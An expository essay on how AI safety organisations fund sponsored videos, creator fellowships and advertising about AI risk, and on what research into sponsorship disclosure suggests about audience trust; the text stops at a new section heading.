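# Paid Communication About AI Risk and Public Trust

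## Who pays for popular communication about AI risk

AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence will do severe harm on a large scale. The term can also cover lost jobs or chatbots that hurt children. AI safety organisations, the nonprofits that work to reduce such harm, worry most that companies will build superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at nearly everything), that nobody will be able to control it, and that humanity may not survive. A few donors have paid for videos on the subject for years. Since 2025 several organisations have gone further and set up programmes to reach the general public through sponsored YouTube episodes, fellowships for TikTok creators, and television advertising.

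Experts disagree about how likely the worst outcomes are. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, most AI experts in universities and industry see no scientific support for claims that humanity is in imminent danger. In *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (2026), Andrea Miotti, who founded the British nonprofit ControlAI, points to Nobel laureates, leading researchers and heads of AI companies who have warned of extinction. Most viewers cannot settle that disagreement themselves and have to decide whom to believe, so it matters who paid the person talking.

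### Why AI safety organisations turned to the public

For most of the past decade, the movement spoke to a small audience. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that wealthy tech donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars on nonprofits and grants aimed at elite institutions, which supplied staff to AI companies, universities, think tanks and the US government. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* calls this an "inside game" and credits it with results including a transparency regime in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and testing requirements in the European Union's AI Act.

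The Trump administration later rescinded the order, and the EU moved to weaken and delay its Act. Meanwhile, the industry had started to spend on politics. In August 2025, backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (US political committees that can spend without limit), with more than $100 million. A few well-placed advisers seem to offer little protection against that much money, and some campaigners concluded that they needed voters' support.

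Miotti argues that preventing superintelligence would take laws and international agreements that require sacrifices from governments. He thinks governments will make those sacrifices only if both they and their citizens understand the danger, and that hardly anyone does at present. He calls this an awareness gap. His claim that few people understand the danger has some outside support. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing professionals who now work on AI safety, found that the public ranks extinction lowest among its possible concerns about AI, below jobs and the effect on human relationships. Whether more awareness would produce the laws is a much harder question, and the evidence so far is mostly ControlAI's own account of its progress with lawmakers.

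Not everyone in the movement wanted the change. The writer Anton Leicht, whose argument Transformer summarises, expects a mass movement to resort to crude slogans and burden policymakers with unworkable proposals. Others fear that AI safety will become a partisan issue, as climate change has in the United States. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, takes concerns about polarisation more seriously than doubts about the public's intelligence, and thinks specialists underestimate what ordinary people can follow. Merve Hickok, who runs the Center for AI & Digital Policy, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the money going into both camps has already polarised the field.

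Building a mass audience from nothing is slow. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, was unusually open about the alternative in its 2025 funding proposal, *Scaling AI safety awareness via content creators*. It planned to work through people who already have millions of followers, because audiences trust the creators they follow and may accept from them messages they would not accept from an institution or an advertisement.

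Funders are therefore paying in large part for the creator's standing with the audience. Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a source, based on how able, well-meaning and honest the source seems. Credibility is an audience's narrower judgment of how believable a source or message is on a given matter. A viewer can find one well-documented video credible without trusting the channel that made it. Trust takes longer to build and carries over between subjects, so a creator who earned it with ten years of chemistry videos can bring it to a video about AI.

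### Forms of payment

Sponsorship means money or benefits that a communicator receives in connection with what they publish, whether the parties call it a fee, a grant, a fellowship or a partnership. Disclosure means telling the audience, in or beside the content, who paid for it.

The simplest arrangement is the sponsored episode. An organisation pays an established channel to make a video on its subject, or to carry a segment about it. ControlAI works this way, and its figures show why. All the videos on its own YouTube channel together drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. One paid collaboration drew 1.6 million, about two hundred times as many, and a sponsored episode of the science channel SciShow drew 1.8 million. Between December 2024 and January 2026 ControlAI published 14 videos with creators who have more than 20 million subscribers between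 them, by Miotti's count. (Subscribers are a generous unit, since most of them will not watch any given video.)

A production grant pays for longer-term work, such as a series, a new channel, or a year of someone's time. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US nonprofit founded in 2014, runs the best-documented scheme. Its *Digital Media Accelerator* funds creators who already have a following or a good idea for reaching new viewers, and it favors those who will cover AI safety regularly. Its examples include a set of YouTube explainers, a TikTok account with daily AI news, and a short series on an education channel about what advanced AI would mean for work. Since September 2026, FLI has given priority to the industry's race to replace people, harms and incidents from advanced systems, and the loss of human control. Grant recipients must disclose the grant "in a manner appropriate for their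 platform", which gives them considerable discretion over how to do so. FLI had funded 30 projects by the time The Philadelphia Inquirer asked, and its application form listed a planned budget of $100,000 a month.

Some channels have received far more than that. Austin Chen and Marcus Abramovitch collected costs for a range of AI safety channels in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (2025). The most expensive by a wide margin was Rational Animations, which makes animated explainers. Abramovitch first added up the grants he could find, $2.785 million from the foundation Open Philanthropy and $400,000 from the FTX Future Fund, and allowed another tenth for smaller donors. The channel then told him the true total was $4,395,132, so his estimate had missed roughly a fifth of the money.

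A creator fellowship pays for a person rather than a piece of content. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley, California, brought together about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks, including former climate activists and a woman who had made videos about novels. Sixty per cent of what they published during the fellowship had to concern AI's effects on society, which could mean workplace automation as well as catastrophe. Mox, a San Francisco work and events space, drew up a plan for a three-month, full-time, in-person program with twenty paid fellows. Besides receiving money, fellows in such programs spend weeks among people who share the funder's view of the subject, and they learn its vocabulary, which most of the Frame fellows did not know when they arrived.

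In a joint production, the organisation and the channel make a video together. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) did this with the video maker Pindex, and its newsletter *New $4 million grants program!* described Pindex as a partner. Viewers will find this form the hardest to classify, because "partner" can describe a fee, shared costs, or two groups that simply like each other's work. Organisations can also pay creators through prizes. FLI's *Keep The Future Human Creative Contest* offered more than $100,000 in prizes for videos, stories and other digital work that engaged with the ideas of one essay. Only the winners are paid, after the work is done, but all entrants have a reason to please the judges.

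A journalism grant pays a reporter or an outlet to cover AI, normally on the understanding that the funder has no say over individual stories. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, for example, places paid fellows in established newsrooms and publishes the publication Transformer. Journalism grants can be hard to distinguish from production grants. FLI's accelerator, for instance, offers support for a newsletter that explains new safety research or a podcast on progress towards artificial general intelligence. The newsletter's writer may well consider herself a reporter, but FLI's list of preferred topics applies to her as much as to someone who makes comedy videos for TikTok.

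Advertising differs from all of these because the organisation speaks for itself and buys only the space. The largest example from an AI safety organisation is FLI's "Protect What's Human", which began on 9 February 2026. Hardin (2026) wrote in FLI's announcement, *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*, that the campaign "could spend up to $8 million", beginning with six- or seven-figure sums in each of Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. News outlets reported that ceiling as the campaign's size, as Combs (2026) did in *'Protect what's human'*. Cardinal & Pine's *NC ad campaign calls for AI regulations to protect what's human* (2026) gives a firmer figure for North Carolina, $1.2 million for television, streaming and online advertisements. The text of the advertisements is about hands, honest work and raising children, and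 a viewer could easily miss that the sponsor's founding concern is extreme risk.

Huxiu's *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* (2026), a Chinese commentary hostile to both sides of the AI debate, describes an agency that recruits builders, teachers and parents as paid creators for "Protect What's Human". FLI's announcement doesn't mention this arrangement. If the report is right, the campaign combines advertising with sponsorship of people who appeal to audiences because they seem unsponsored. However, the commentary is a polemic, and the claim needs better evidence.

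Organisations can also help creators without paying them. CeSIA gave one French YouTuber about 20 hours of free fact-checking and advice on his arguments for a video that passed 4 million views. It still counts that work as a "material connection", the term in US advertising rules for a tie that the audience should hear about, and reports that the creators it advised named CeSIA in their video descriptions. That classification seems right, because free expert labour is valuable to a creator and shapes the script more directly than money would.

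### The donors and the sums

Most of the organisations that pay creators depend on a few rich donors. The largest donor is Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, who gives through the foundation Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until late 2025). Another is Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee. The Philadelphia Inquirer names the two men as the movement's most influential donors. Both also invested early in Anthropic, a leading AI company. Fortune (2025) adds Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, and Sam Bankman-Fried, whose fortune disappeared with the fraud at his exchange FTX.

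Critics most often quote a figure of a billion dollars. This is Nirit Weiss-Blatt's total for what these four donors together have put into studying or reducing existential risk from AI. Weiss-Blatt has spent years mapping the groups that warn about AI and strongly disapproves of them. Fortune reported that David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, used her research to argue that public distrust of AI is manufactured. The total alone is not enough to support that argument, because it covers study as well as persuasion, and for most of the period in question the movement hardly talked to the public.

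The sums known to have gone into popular communication are much smaller. CeSIA estimated that Open Philanthropy gave the animation channel Kurzgesagt about $2 million a year for some ten videos with around 5 million views each, or four cents a view. This is a rough guess, because CeSIA did not know the terms of the deal, and it counted "related topics" so broadly that many of the videos had nothing to do with AI. FLI's accelerator, at $100,000 a month, would cost $1.2 million a year, the same amount FLI spent on advertising in North Carolina alone. Political persuasion now receives more money than either of these. In July 2026 the advocacy group Public First Action announced a $15 million project to win conservatives over to AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). The industry's side pays influencers too, more than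 80 of them and mostly without disclosure, if Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* (2026) is correct.

### How funders compare channels

A donor with $100,000 to give has to choose between an animation studio, a podcast and someone with a phone. Chen works at Manifund, a website through which donors fund small projects, and he and Abramovitch wanted for AI safety what the charity evaluator GiveWell provides for global health: a common unit, so that donors can see where a dollar does most. Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute, and they rank channels by how many of these each dollar buys:

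(views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm) ÷ cost

The first three terms give the minutes people spent watching. Where a creator did not supply figures, Abramovitch assumed the average viewer watched 33% of a video. Cost includes the creator's time at a market salary, even if the creator was unpaid. Income from advertisements and sponsors is subtracted.

The three weights are matters of judgement. Qa, audience quality, is 1 for a random person from the world's population and rises with influence, wealth or talent. Chen and Abramovitch expect most values to fall between 1 and 10, but suggest that an audience consisting only of the US president might deserve a billion. Qf, message fidelity, measures how well the video makes its point and how important the point is, compared with an average video by Robert Miles, who has explained AI safety on YouTube for about ten years. If a funder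 would trade four minutes of another video for one minute of an average Miles video, the other video's Qf is one quarter. Qm, message alignment, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how close the message is to the one the funder most wants people to hear.

In an example with invented numbers, a 10-minute video has 1 million views, and the average viewer watches 40% of it.

1,000,000 × 10 × 0.4 = 4 million viewer-minutes

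Suppose the funder rates the audience at 2, fidelity at 0.5 and alignment at 0.8. These weights multiply to 0.8, which gives 3.2 million quality-adjusted viewer-minutes. If the video cost $20,000, it scores 160 per dollar. A funder who rates the audience at 6 and keeps the other two weights would score the same video at 480 per dollar.

Good channels score between 150 and 300 on the real data. For comparison, Chen and Abramovitch calculate that a dollar spent promoting existing YouTube videos buys about 8 viewer-minutes, and that paying people the average world wage to watch would buy 10. Abramovitch did not think funders should move large amounts of money based on the results alone, but Mox used them to justify its fellowship, citing 120 viewer-minutes per dollar as an opportunity for "attention arbitrage".

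The first complaints were about the data. Michaël Trazzi, who makes AI safety videos and ranked near the bottom, commented on the Effective Altruism Forum version of the analysis, *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, that his viewing figures were wrong by a factor of ten and his costs were three times too high. His corrections raised his short videos' score from 18 to 389 per dollar, making them among the most cost-effective in the ranking. He also pointed out that the 17 million views credited to FLI's podcast were for FLI's whole channel, and that the podcast had about 1 million. Abramovitch accepted that there would be mistakes but defended the cost figures, arguing that unpaid time is still a resource and that creators could otherwise improve their scores by not paying themselves.

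They also disagreed about views that a channel buys through advertising. Trazzi thought these views inflate the score if the viewers do not like what they see. Abramovitch answered that the cost already includes the advertising.

The weights are a deeper problem because they can affect the result more than everything else combined. Abramovitch put Miles's costs at about $1 million and his viewing at 31.6 million minutes, or about 32 minutes per dollar. Miles's audience weight of 12 raises that to around 380 if the other two weights are 1. The 12 came from asking about fifty people which AI safety YouTubers they watched. All of them named Miles first, and three said they worked in the field because of him. This is evidence of influence, but apparently among people who already cared about the subject, and it has little bearing on how a stranger responds to a sponsored science video. Trazzi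 had weights of 0.1 and 0.2, and pointed out that his own second most popular video was an interview with Miles.

The formula is linear, so a million people who watch for one minute count the same as ten thousand who watch for a hundred, though a viewer's hundredth minute probably has less effect than the first. Minutes are also only a proxy for what the funder hopes will follow, such as a change of career or a letter to a politician. ControlAI counts the letters directly, and Miotti reports that about 30,000 people have sent more than 160,000 messages to British and American lawmakers. But counting messages favours videos that do little except ask viewers to send one.

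For a sponsor relying on a creator's good name, the most serious gap in the formula is that it has no term for trust gained or lost. Fidelity is the closest term, and a careful rater could mark down a video that viewers understood but did not believe, but the definition does not require this. A creator who tells her audience that part of the sponsor's case does not convince her even loses alignment points for departing from the sponsor's preferred message, although her candour may be what makes the rest believable.

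Suppose that a clear sponsorship label at the start of the invented video would drive away 5% of its viewers. The video would then score 152 per dollar with the label and 160 without it, so a funder who goes by the score has a reason to leave the label off. If the payment later becomes public and a fifth of the audience stops watching the creator, the unlabelled video's score stays at 160. The loss appears only in the view counts of later videos, where nobody would connect it with the missing label. If some of those viewers also stop believing other people who warn about AI, that loss of trust isn't recorded anywhere.

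## What disclosure of sponsorship does to trust

Many advertising studies, mostly of branded products, have found that labeling a message as sponsored makes people believe it slightly less on average. A funder who leaves the label off a video presumably expects this effect. Its size depends on the label's wording, when the audience sees it, and whether they notice it. Studies of doctors and paid advisers add two complications. Readers who know that money can bias a source may not apply that knowledge, and people who have to disclose a payment may behave worse afterward.

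### Four steps from label to judgement

Most research on sponsorship starts from the persuasion knowledge model, which Marian Friestad and Peter Wright published in 1994. Persuasion knowledge is what people learn over a lifetime about attempts to influence them, for instance that a free sample usually comes with a sales pitch. They use it when they suspect someone is trying to change their mind.

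The viewer of a sponsored video first has to notice the disclosure. She then recognises that the video is at least partly an attempt to persuade her, and infers a motive. Finally, she copes with the attempt by discounting the message, arguing with it, or accepting it anyway. Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues (2020) note in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* that coping does not have to mean resistance, although researchers on sponsored content usually assume that it does. Friestad and Wright also described how recognising a persuasion attempt changes its meaning. A chemistry presenter's warning about superintelligence may sound like a personal worry until the viewer learns that somebody paid for the episode and starts to hear the warning as part of the presenter's job.

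Any of these steps can fail, and the first often does. *Informing Consumers about 'Hidden' Advertising* (Boerman and van Reijmersdal, 2016) collects figures from earlier experiments. Among people who watched a television programme or film with a disclosure, 16% remembered it in one study, 48% in another and 76% in a third. The figures were 19% and 47% for labels on video news releases (publicity films that stations broadcast as news) and 29% for labelled advertorials in print. In an eye-tracking study, between 8% and 94% of viewers looked at the disclosure, depending on its form. Viewers who are absorbed in a programme remember disclosures less well, which is a problem when sponsors choose creators because they are absorbing.

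A sponsorship label can affect trust only if people notice it. In one television experiment, a disclosure activated persuasion knowledge only in viewers who remembered seeing it. In an experiment on news releases, only viewers who remembered the disclosure changed their opinion of the item's credibility. These comparisons may exaggerate the label's effect. Researchers can randomly assign who is shown a label but not who notices it, and the people who notice may have been warier from the start.

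Viewers can also see a disclosure without understanding it. Boerman and van Reijmersdal advise keeping a disclosure on screen for at least three seconds and using text to explain a logo. A vague word such as "partner" would probably not make the sponsorship clear either. Viewers who recognise sponsored material unaided, however, learn nothing from the label.

At the third step, the viewer may accept that the creator took money and still see no reason to worry. Cain's doctoral dissertation on conflicts of interest, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, cites research on patients, many of whom readily agree that such conflicts affect doctors in general, though few can imagine that their own doctor is affected. Followers of a YouTube presenter may well make the same exception for her. Cain also argues that most people think of bias as deliberate dishonesty, although much of it is unconscious. A viewer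 who is sure that the presenter would never lie to her therefore sees no bias to correct for.

Even a viewer who wants to correct for the payment has to guess by how much, and people are bad at this. In an experiment that Cain describes, people added 400 to the last three digits of their phone number, treated the result as a year, and said whether Attila the Hun's defeat in Europe came before or after it. Then they guessed the actual year, which was 451. Higher numbers led to later guesses. If an unrelated number can influence people's estimates this way, a presenter's figure for the chance of human extinction will probably have some effect even on a viewer who has resolved to ignore it.

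Disclosure can also work in the communicator's favour. Company managers who volunteer bad news about future earnings seem more credible for it, at least in the short term, according to a study that Cain cites. A creator who announces her sponsor might gain credibility in the same way.

### The average effect and what changes it

Eisend and colleagues pooled 61 papers with 57 separate data sets and 278,791 respondents. The studies compared people who saw sponsored content with and without a disclosure. The results are reported as correlations, where zero means the disclosure made no difference and a negative correlation means it lowered the response.

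| Response to the disclosure | Average correlation | Data sets |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the content as advertising | +0.26 | 19 |
| Understanding the intent to persuade | +0.26 | 17 |
| Recognising the brand afterwards | +0.29 | 4 |
| Resistance, such as scepticism or feeling deceived | +0.11 | 10 |
| Credibility of the source or message | −0.13 | 26 |
| Attitude to the brand | −0.11 | 33 |
| Opinion of the source, such as a vlogger | −0.05 (marginal) | 11 |
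| Attitude to the message | −0.06 (not significant) | 8 |
| Intention to buy or act | −0.02 (not significant) | 19 |

A correlation of −0.13 means that, if ratings follow a bell curve, about 60 of every 100 viewers who saw no label would find the content more credible than the average viewer who saw one. If the label had no effect, about 50 would. For opinion of the vlogger, the figure is about 54. That is good news for creators, but the credibility measure mixes judgements of the person with judgements of the message. The pooled credibility figure therefore can't show whether viewers who mark down one sponsored video also think less of the presenter's other work.

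Eisend and colleagues also estimated how the steps connect. Recognising that something is advertising slightly raised credibility when the other steps were held constant (+0.09). Understanding the intent to persuade lowered it (−0.26), and so did resistance (−0.24). Disclosure raises that understanding by about 0.26, so this route lowers credibility by 0.26 × 0.26, or about 0.07, which is half of the total loss. Audiences seem to mind an attempt to persuade them more than the fact that something is an advertisement. The estimate is rough because some of the links between the steps rest on only three or four correlations.

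Disclosure was linked to a much larger loss of credibility when it came after the content (a correlation of −0.42) than at other times (−0.01). The correlation was −0.06 for disclosures before the content and 0.00 for those during it. A plausible reason for the larger loss after the content is that people who learn of the payment only at the end have already given the speaker the benefit of the doubt and feel tricked. But the comparison is between different studies, and Eisend and colleagues tested each feature separately, so the studies with late disclosures may have differed from the rest in other ways. They also supplied only 15 of the 82 estimates.

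An early label could also look harmless because people forget it. Boerman and van Reijmersdal report that viewers remember a disclosure in the middle or at the end of a programme better than one at the beginning. On the present evidence, the middle is the best place, since people remember the disclosure there and do not seem to hold it against the speaker. The French creators whom CeSIA advised put theirs in the video description, which is harder to compare with these positions because many viewers will never open it, and those who do may well open it after watching.

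Plain wording seems to inform people best without a greater loss of credibility. Disclosures that contained the word "advertising" had roughly twice the effect on recognition (0.42 against 0.20), and Eisend and colleagues found no loss of credibility with them (+0.01, against −0.15 for other wordings). Disclosures that mentioned the intent to persuade had more than twice the usual effect on understanding it, and the credibility loss was no larger. This is odd if understanding the intent is what lowers credibility. Perhaps people also see a blunt label as honest, which would offset the loss, but each of these results is based on only six or seven estimates and could easily change.

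The loss of credibility was much larger in American samples (−0.23) than elsewhere (−0.03), which matters for AI safety organisations because much of the sponsorship is for American audiences. Labels have also become less harmful to brands over the years, perhaps because people have got used to them, but the effect on credibility showed no such trend.

Influencers are closer to the AI case than product placement in films is, but the evidence on them is inconsistent. Pan, Blut and colleagues (2024), in *Influencer marketing effectiveness*, drew on 251 papers. Some of the research they review found that an overt label lowered followers' opinion of the product and their intention to buy it, while other research found the opposite. They explain the favourable results by noting that followers can take a disclosure as a sign of honesty. Many of the experiments are small, and the stakes for participants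 are low. One on YouTube disclosures used a juice and had 160 participants, and one on Instagram used energy bars and had 355. Chance alone would produce some contradictory findings at that scale. Some of the disagreement may still be real, since followers can hear the same label as candour or as a confession, depending on the creator.

### Doctors who read about drug trials

Medical research is a harder test than energy bars because the readers are experts and their decisions matter. In the best-known study, published in 2012, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues asked American internists to judge short abstracts of invented trials of three invented drugs, for high blood fats, diabetes and angina. Of 503 internists, 269 took part, according to a summary from the New England Journal of Medicine's service for clinicians. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest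 disclosures* explains that every doctor read three abstracts, which between them covered three levels of scientific rigour and three versions of the funding: a large drug company, a public research agency, or no funder mentioned.

The doctors were good at telling strong trials from weak ones. But when trials were equally rigorous, they rated a company-funded trial as less rigorous than one with no stated funder, had less confidence in its results, and were less willing to prescribe the drug. The journal's editor objected that doctors should go by the quality of the full study report. NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), a post on the journal's own blog, defended the doctors because no abstract can show whether a company hid its negative studies or chose a weak drug for the comparison.

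Seven years later, Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, reported a similar experiment with a different result. They wrote four versions of an abstract about a fictitious antipsychotic, "vinquerine". The drug either beat the standard treatment or only equalled it, and the abstract either disclosed company funding or did not. The versions with a disclosure named the company that had paid for the trial in a line at the bottom and listed the second author as its consultant. The researchers emailed one version to each of 1,566 Dutch psychiatrists, and 395 completed the survey.

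Psychiatrists rated the abstract's credibility on a ten-point scale. Those who saw the disclosure gave it an average of 4.64, and those who did not gave it 4.76, a difference of 0.12. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 0.47 with disclosure to a gain of 0.28. The result of the trial mattered more. Psychiatrists gave the abstract an average of 5.10 when the new drug was no better than the old one and 4.29 when it was better, so they did react to signs that a result might be too good to be true.

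The psychiatrists did not react to the funding, but later in the survey they gave an average score of 8.0 out of 10 to the statement that a drug company can influence study results, and 6.9 to the statement that its money makes results less valid. Tijdink and colleagues found that even the psychiatrists who held these opinions most strongly did not judge the company-funded abstract more harshly.

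A third trial found an effect in the same direction as the Dutch one, but the evidence is weaker. Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014), in *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, took 75 real abstracts of company-funded drug trials, removed anything that could identify them, and gave one each to 354 French general practitioners. Average confidence in the conclusions, out of ten, was 3.6 with no disclosure, 3.8 when the abstract named the funder, and 3.2 when it also listed the authors' ties to the company. None of these differences was statistically significant. The trial had only enough participants to detect a large effect, and the confidence interval for the fullest disclosure includes a loss of 1.3 points.

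Tijdink and colleagues suggest that the American internists reacted when the others apparently did not because internists may be more critical of industry than psychiatrists. Differences in method, such as the use of three drugs rather than one, may also have contributed. They add that some of their own readers may have overlooked the disclosure, or may have assumed that a company had paid for a trial of a new antipsychotic, with or without a disclosure. All seven psychiatrists who tested the abstract beforehand noticed the disclosure, which makes it less likely that readers overlooked it.

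The design of the American study probably explains more. According to NEJM, the internists knew that the trials were invented and that the study was about funding disclosure. Each of them also saw different funders one after another, so they could hardly overlook the funding. The Dutch and French doctors read one abstract each and did not know what the researchers were studying. In terms of the persuasion knowledge model, all the doctors probably had persuasion knowledge, but only the internists had a strong prompt to use it.

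The two results are also closer than they seem. The effect sizes in the Dutch paper imply that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.9 points. The average loss of credibility in Eisend's pooled studies would therefore be about half a point on the Dutch scale, just outside the interval. So the psychiatrists probably reacted less than consumers do to advertising, but a small loss of credibility is still quite possible.

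Someone who watches a single sponsored video about AI is in much the same position as the Dutch psychiatrists. She isn't thinking about funding, and a brief label may have no effect. If a newspaper then runs a story on who pays for AI safety videos, she knows that funding is the issue and can compare creators, as the internists could. A disclosure that seemed harmless in the first week could start to matter months later, when somebody gives the audience a reason to think about it.

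### When disclosure changes the adviser

All these studies hold the message fixed and vary the label. In practice, the person who discloses also writes the message and may write it differently because of the disclosure. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested this with jars of coins.

In one experiment, a participant estimated how much money was in a jar and earned more for an accurate guess. Another participant, the adviser, knew a broad range that contained the value and suggested a figure. In the version with a conflict of interest, the adviser earned more when the estimate was too high. Only some guessers learned of this conflict. The experiment involved 146 students and six jars that held between $10.01 and $27.06, according to *COI disclosure not a surefire remedy*.

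When the guessers knew about the incentive, the advisers inflated their figures further, and the guessers did not discount the advice enough to end up closer to the truth, as supporters of disclosure hope they will. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) describes two possible reasons. Advisers may feel licensed to push harder because they have given fair warning and the listener can look after herself. They may also exaggerate on purpose because they expect the listener to discount what they say.

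The finding that disclosure leads advisers to give more biased advice has held up well. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reported further experiments, and when Sunita Sah repeated the main one in 2019, she again found more biased advice with disclosure. The effect on listeners is much weaker. In both the original and the replication, people who knew about the conflict of interest did not clearly guess higher, guess less accurately or discount the advice more than those who did not. Disclosure failed to protect them, but these later experiments do not show that it left them worse off.

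Other researchers replied that the game leaves out what keeps advisers honest in real life. When Koch and Schmidt let advisers build a reputation over several rounds and gave listeners feedback, disclosure reduced bias. Church and Kuang found the same when listeners could punish bad advice. Sah argued from her own experiments that disclosure makes doctors more careful by reminding them of a professional norm to put patients first.

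Cain and Banker answer that these experiments made lying unrealistically easy to detect. Koch and Schmidt's advisers knew the true value within a very narrow range, so feedback often proved that an adviser had lied in the previous round. In Church and Kuang's experiment, once the listener had asked for sanctions, the system automatically punished every liar, even if she did not suspect a lie. In some of Sah's designs, the medical advisers knew that one option was clearly better for the patient, so they could not plausibly defend recommending the other. Real experts can usually believe in good faith that what suits them is also right. Cain has his own earlier findings to defend, but the point about deniability is good, and Church and Kuang concede much of it in their paper.

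A later experiment kept the coin jars but let advisers build reputations. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021), Deck and Tracy conclude that compulsory disclosure can still make matters worse, and that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. This is somewhat reassuring for creators, who compete for viewers, but competition disciplines an adviser only if clients can eventually tell good advice from bad.

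Unlike the student with the coin jar, a YouTube presenter speaks to the same people every week and has years of goodwill to lose. This should restrain her, as should a flat fee, which doesn't rise with the number of viewers she frightens, although her chance of another contract may depend on pleasing the sponsor. But her claims can't be checked the way the contents of a jar can. If she overstates the probability of a catastrophe, no event in the next few years is likely to prove it, and she may sincerely believe the figure. Cain and Banker's argument implies that disclosure does the least good in this situation. Saying "This video is sponsored, so make up your own minds" might make her feel free to make a stronger claim than she otherwise would.

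The same line of research found another harmful effect of disclosure: patients and clients sometimes follow advice they distrust because refusing it would look like an accusation. Cain and Banker report that this pressure weakens when people can decline out of the adviser's sight, so it matters less for video, where a viewer at home can close the window. A fellow on a paid residential programme may find it harder to refuse advice because she eats lunch with the people who fund her.

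Disclosure rules can also change how sponsors spend their money. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* cites research on American laws that make drug companies report what they pay doctors. After the federal law took effect, average payments hardly changed, but the companies paid fewer doctors and gave them more. In states that published the payments, doctors who had accepted less than $100 received less, and those who had accepted more than $100 received more. If creators react similarly, those with only a slight interest in AI safety will turn down small sponsorships they would have to disclose, and the money will go to people who depend on it more. More encouragingly, a Massachusetts disclosure law led doctors to write fewer prescriptions for several common classes of drug, both branded and generic.

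For these reasons, Cain's co-author Don Moore says in *COI disclosure not a surefire remedy* that reformers should try to remove conflicts of interest, not just disclose them. Yet Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that almost every policy on such conflicts relies on disclosure. Disclosure is inexpensive and lets everyone carry on as before.

### From products to causes

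None of these experiments tested a sponsorship label on a message about AI risk. Their results apply to a ControlAI episode only by analogy, and some parts of the analogy are sounder than others.

The findings on attention should apply almost unchanged to videos about superintelligence. People overlook small, brief or cryptic labels whatever the subject, and this topic would not make them read the description box more carefully. The finding that experts may not apply what they know about funding probably carries over too, since viewers of a science channel have less practice with such questions than psychiatrists do.

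The analogy with commercial sponsorship is weakest when viewers infer a motive. A viewer who sees that a juice company paid for a video about juice knows at once what the company wants. An AI safety organisation has nothing to sell, so the viewer may conclude that it is sincerely worried, or may suspect a political aim that she can't identify. The creator's motive is more familiar. Either kind of sponsor pays her a fee, and a viewer can reasonably wonder whether she would have raised the subject without it.

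The effect of disclosure also depends on how much the audience cares. Eisend and colleagues found a substantial loss of credibility for products that people buy without much thought (−0.30) and almost none for products they think hard about (−0.04). If causes work the same way, people who already follow the AI debate will hardly react to a label, because they judge the arguments for themselves. Casual viewers, whom sponsors pay popular creators to reach, would react more. But the −0.30 figure is based on 14 estimates, and a frightening claim about the future may engage even a casual viewer more than a routine purchase does.

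A viewer who distrusts a sponsored juice review can buy the juice and taste it. There is no comparable test for a sponsored warning about AI, so a viewer who distrusts one must find other experts to believe. The same loss of credibility could therefore do more harm to the warning than to the review.

Sponsors who want immediate action have less cause for concern, because the effect of disclosure on intentions was close to zero in a pool of more than 137,000 people. An organisation that counts messages to lawmakers, as ControlAI does, would probably lose few of them by disclosing its sponsorship, provided that writing to a politician resembles buying a product in this respect. The experiments are weaker evidence about lasting trust, because they mostly measure what people think shortly after a single exposure, whereas a creator gains or loses her audience's trust over years.

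A direct test would not be expensive. Researchers could randomly assign viewers to watch one of four versions of a sponsored episode about AI, with no disclosure or with one at the start, middle or end. They would ask whether viewers noticed the disclosure, how credible they found the warning, and how far they trusted the presenter. A month later, they could show the same people an unsponsored video by the same presenter and ask again. They would need about 220 viewers per version for an 80% chance of detecting a credibility loss as large as Eisend and colleagues found. Detecting the smaller effect on opinion of the source would require about 1,350 per version. A study with a few hundred people could therefore show that disclosure makes a warning less believable but miss any damage to the presenter's reputation.

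## How the sponsor's identity changes the reaction

How viewers react to a sponsorship label depends on who the sponsor is. If a chip maker pays for a cheerful video about AI, most people will see a commercial motive. They may credit a charity with honest concern, and they won't recognize the names of many sponsors.

*Reading the Fine Print* (Lesenyie, 2020) starts from a 1998 theory by the political scientists Lupia and McCubbins. In this theory, a speaker can persuade people who know little about a subject if they believe the speaker knows it well and wants the same outcome they do. If they suspect the speaker has different aims, something else has to keep the speaker honest, such as a penalty for lying or the threat that somebody will check. A group that shares the audience's concern meets the condition of shared aims, but a company that profits when people believe its message does not.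 When people don't know the sponsor, they have little to judge it by except its name, which the sponsor chose.

Viewers cannot check a warning about superintelligence for themselves, so they have to rely heavily on what they think the sponsor wants.

### A company among the researchers

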